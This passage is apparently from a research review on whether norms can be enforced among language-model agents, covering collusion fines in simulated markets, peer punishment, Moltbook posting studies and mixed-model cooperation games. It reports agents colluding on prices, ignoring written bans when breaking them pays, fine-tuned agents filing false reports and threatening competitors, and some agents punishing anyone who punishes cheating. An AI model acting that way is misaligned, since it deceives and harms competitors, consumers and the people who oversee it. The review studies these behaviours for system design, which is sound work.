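| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Each column covers 90 runs. Enforcement lowered the average grade by about 1.3 standard deviations compared with no governance, and by 1.2 compared with the written rule. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 a large effect. The grade fell in all six model line-ups, three of which paired models from different companies. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs of identical models when nobody stopped them.

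The written rule had no reliable effect. With two copies of Grok-4 Fast, the average grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but with two copies of GPT-5 Mini it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Each average comes from only 15 runs, so some of the difference may be chance.

A ban without consequences can fail when breaking it is profitable and the agent's owner has asked for profit. The constitution even repeated that firms should maximise their own profit. But language models do follow some written rules. In *ScrapeBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 usually obeyed a ban on scraping once its instructions contained the full text and a legal warning, while Qwen3 Max usually didn't. Designers can expect stated rules to work on some models and not others, and probably least well where breaking them brings the most gain.

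The experiment is weaker evidence about the penalties themselves, because the notices also advised firms to "diversify across commodities", which directly lowers the collusion grade. Some firms might have followed this advice without any fines. A fourth condition with the same notices but no fines would show whether the fines had an effect of their own. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also chose the fines and credits after trying several versions in pilot runs, but they tested only one constitution.

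The penalties mostly corrected collusion rather than preventing it. The system acted against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 427 fines in total, and the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. The system also needed the power to take money from the firms, which a marketplace has if it handles its sellers' payments. The posting site's designer would instead have to use something agents need on the site, such as tokens or posting limits.

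### Will agents enforce norms on each other?

If the designer can't impose fines, the agents might punish each other. Anagnou and Salge describe two experiments from 2024 which found that the results depend heavily on the model. In the first, by Vallinder and Hughes, 12 agents running the same model decided how much to give each other over 12 rounds. Each agent wrote its strategy as a single sentence. After each game, the higher-scoring half survived, and new agents read the survivors' advice before writing their strategies.

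Over ten such generations, giving increased among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among copies of GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Flash populations often collapsed. When agents could spend resources to punish each other, Claude agents did so rarely and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources.

In their second experiment, Horiguchi and colleagues had language models play a version of Axelrod's norms game. The agents could develop his metanorm of punishing those that let cheating pass. But when prompts told them to be very bold and vengeful, agents in two of ten runs cheated almost universally and punished anyone who punished cheating. Horiguchi and colleagues think the other agents saw punishing cheaters as "behavior that disrupted order".

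This couldn't happen in Axelrod's original simulation, because his program fixed what counted as an offence. Language-model agents decide that for themselves, so their willingness to punish can protect cheating as well as honesty. These language models are all obsolete now, and the exact results are weak evidence about current ones. A designer still has to check what agents are punishing before encouraging them to punish more.

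Training on an unrelated subject can also affect how agents use their power to enforce norms. Ye and Steinhardt trained agents on bad advice and insecure code, and agents that received more of this training filed more false reports. A few of the trained agents also threatened competitors or tried to recruit others to report them.

Moltbook lets researchers look for enforcement outside the laboratory. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. (OpenClaw is the software that typically runs these agents.) To find posts that might lead other agents to do something risky, they flagged any post containing words such as "run", "use", "must" or "how to", which picked out 7,173 posts (18.4%). They counted a comment as an objection if it contained a phrase such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this".

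Objections made up a larger share of replies to flagged posts than of replies to other posts, but they were still uncommon. Most comments were neutral, and more endorsed a post than objected to one. Manik and Wang don't state the objection rates in their text, so a designer can't use the study to predict how often an agent would get a warning.

The method is also crude. A post that begins "you must read this poem" counts as an instruction, and a reply of "this isn't risky" may count as an objection. The sample has about one comment for every seven posts. According to *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026), Moltbook had about 16 comments per post by 9 February, so the sample probably left out most of the discussion.

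Nobody observed whether any agent carried out the instructions, or whether authors stopped posting them after a warning. Even with that data, the warnings might not reflect a norm among Moltbook's agents. A model that learned in training to warn people about dangerous commands would do the same on a site where nobody had ever enforced anything. Anagnou and Salge call this an emulated regularity, because the model reproduces a human pattern that its own group has never maintained.

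*MoltNet* provides somewhat clearer evidence of objections, though only verbal ones. Of 886 posts discussing the automated trading messages that had flooded the site, 305 were complaints. Some came from communities the messages hadn't reached, which suggests that agents objected to more than the clutter in their own community.

### How much of Moltbook was people?

All this assumes that the agents were acting on their own. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to measure how far people were directing them. OpenClaw agents normally wake at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, and decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any time, which makes its timing irregular. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. A result below 0.5 suggested an autonomous agent, and a result above 1 suggested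 human involvement.

Of 9,838 authors, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six phenomena that had made headlines, such as an apparent religion, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

The timing test can miss autonomous agents in two ways. An agent that wakes every four hours but posts only half the time, at random, scores about 0.7, so many of the agents with middling scores may have been autonomous too. A single long interruption raises the score more. An agent that posts 30 times at four-hour intervals, apart from one two-day gap, scores about 1.5 even if no one ever prompted it.

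A 44-hour shutdown of the site, after which every agent had to reconnect, gives Li some independent support. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This is what one would expect if people who closely watched their agents also prompted them. Still, *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* estimates that only 15–20% of active posters had some human steering, based on posting patterns and what profiles disclosed. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 61 days of activity, makes no estimate, because Moltbook doesn't verify whether an agent, a person or both are behind an account.

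Even an agent that posts on schedule may be following its owner's wishes. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the text files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and concludes that the agent is more like a programmable persona than an independent actor. *MoltNet* reports contrary evidence. Only 5.8% of posts closely matched the agent's public description, hardly more than the 5% expected from pairing posts and descriptions at random. Both could be right, since a short public description may have little to do with the owner's private instructions.

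Designers may therefore do better to target owners than agents. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have, an average of 88 each. Li also found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments. After the platform intervened, their share fell to 0.5%, a larger change than disapproval from other agents has produced on Moltbook.

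### What happens when different models meet?

Experiments with copies of one model can badly mislead a designer about a mixed population. In the shared-pool game, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time, usually by each contributing exactly 2 units per round. Huynh and colleagues then replaced one copy with Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute nothing in the last round. The mixed group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, often falling short by that one contribution.

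Groups that included more generous models could make up for the loss. A norm that works only if everybody does exactly their share is therefore risky in an open system, and a designer should ask for a little more than the group needs. Relying on one model is also dangerous. In groups of six copies of Qwen, almost all the copies skipped the last payment together, and the groups reached the target in only 2% of games.

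As Huynh and colleagues replaced more players with Grok 4.20, which contributed far more than its share, most of the other models contributed less. With five Grok players, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed about half its fair share. This fits the earlier point that committed agents can't spread a norm by example alone when following it requires a sacrifice.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, found the same problem with stronger models. They put Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol and three open-source models (Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash) together in two simulated worlds. In the first, apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, and agents earn points only by collecting apples. In the second, apples grow back only if agents leave some on nearby trees.

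At the river, Claude did more and more of the cleaning while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. The group collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but Claude earned far less than it had among its own copies. In the orchard, Claude soon gave up leaving apples on the trees because the others took them. It wrote in one of its notes, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile." The trees were bare about as early as in the other models' own teams, and much earlier than in a team of Claude agents.

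One willing agent can therefore supply something for everyone, but it can't make up for others taking too much. On the posting site, a few conscientious agents could check everybody's images, but they couldn't reduce spam by posting less themselves. Guo and colleagues ran each experiment on only three sets of hidden rules, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

The mix of models may also change over time if owners copy whichever model earns the most. Huynh and colleagues calculated that copying within a single group of six favours the smallest contributor, because the player that contributes least to the shared pool keeps the most. When the risk was 90%, this copying led to a success rate of 47%, compared with 76% if owners chose models at random. In a population of 30 that mixed freely, copying favoured Gemini, which contributed its exact share. Small closed communities could therefore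 be the worst places for a norm that requires individual sacrifice.

Weaker models differ just as much. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 94–100% for Mistral and 28–37% for Phi3 in the same mixed networks. The same norm could look well established or nearly absent depending on which model most owners were using at the time.

### Do these experiments tell us about real agents?

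Anagnou and Salge object that experimenters usually build the stakes into the prompt. The donor game's prompt included an instruction to finish with as many units as possible, so the norms that followed were largely what one would predict from the payoffs. Models may also recognise a famous game from their training data, and prompts in one public goods experiment named the game.

Experimenters also set the payoffs in studies of people, but Anagnou and Salge reply that we know a lot about what people care about outside the laboratory and very little about what language models act as if they care about.

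Built-in stakes are realistic for some purposes. Sellers do tell their agents to make money, so the Cournot experiment is a reasonable model of a market with such sellers. It is a worse guide to agents with vaguer instructions. Anagnou and Salge imagine a purchasing agent that should "get a good deal" but has also learned to be helpful, including to the supplier's agent. No payoff table shows how this agent will weigh the two aims against each other.

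Agents' recognition of the games seems unlikely to explain everything. Guo and colleagues drew the effects of the cleaning tools from about 58 million possible sets of rules, so agents couldn't have memorised them. But the basic dilemma was still familiar, and the strongest model discussed it in its notes. When Huynh and colleagues removed the wording that named the type of game, most models contributed about as much as before.

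There is also evidence of the opposite problem, that agents ignore the stakes. *Same Method, Different Task* describes 141 agents that could stay solvent only by extracting a lot, which would have harmed nobody. None extracted the maximum, and 22% to 32% became insolvent. They may have been following the cooperative story in the prompt instead of the payoffs, though the experiment couldn't rule out other explanations.

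It is also not enough for a simulated group to resemble a human one overall. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports populations whose overall results partly matched those of humans, although individual agents responded to their neighbours differently than people did. Changing who meets whom could therefore have a very different result among agents than among people.

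The experiments are still useful, but each result has been shown only for the model and instructions tested until someone has varied both. What the researchers measure also matters. Anagnou and Salge warn that an agent may respond to a penalty by apologising and promising to change, and then carry on as before.

### Have the methods faced agents with different owners?

Agents that run on different companies' models can still have the same owner. In the Cournot experiment, the two firms sometimes ran on different models, but one research team wrote both sets of instructions. Real owners write conflicting instructions, change them after a fine, and replace a model that stops making money.

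| Means of control | A test on language models | Whose agents |
|---|---|---|
| Committed agents | Ashery and colleagues | Copies of one model |
| Public rulings | Sarkar and colleagues | One agent among scripted villagers |
| Reports by other agents | Ye and Steinhardt | Good and bad versions of one base model |
| Written rules and fines | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Copies of one model, and pairs from two companies |
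| Limits on newcomers | Zerhoudi and colleagues | Thousands of real owners, but no control group |

There seems to be no comparable test on language models of promised payments that never fall due, or of rules that agents help to write. The promised payments would be easy to try in the laboratory, and the contributions at zero risk are a good reason not to assume that such payments would work.

The evidence from real owners comes from Moltbook, crawlers and Wikipedia, and mostly concerns limits, blocks and requests. Limits and blocks changed what happened on a site much more reliably than requests. But nobody assigned them at random, so other changes at the same time may explain part of the effect. A randomised trial would avoid this problem, but the site would have to randomise owners rather than accounts, because otherwise someone with 88 agents would have some in each group.
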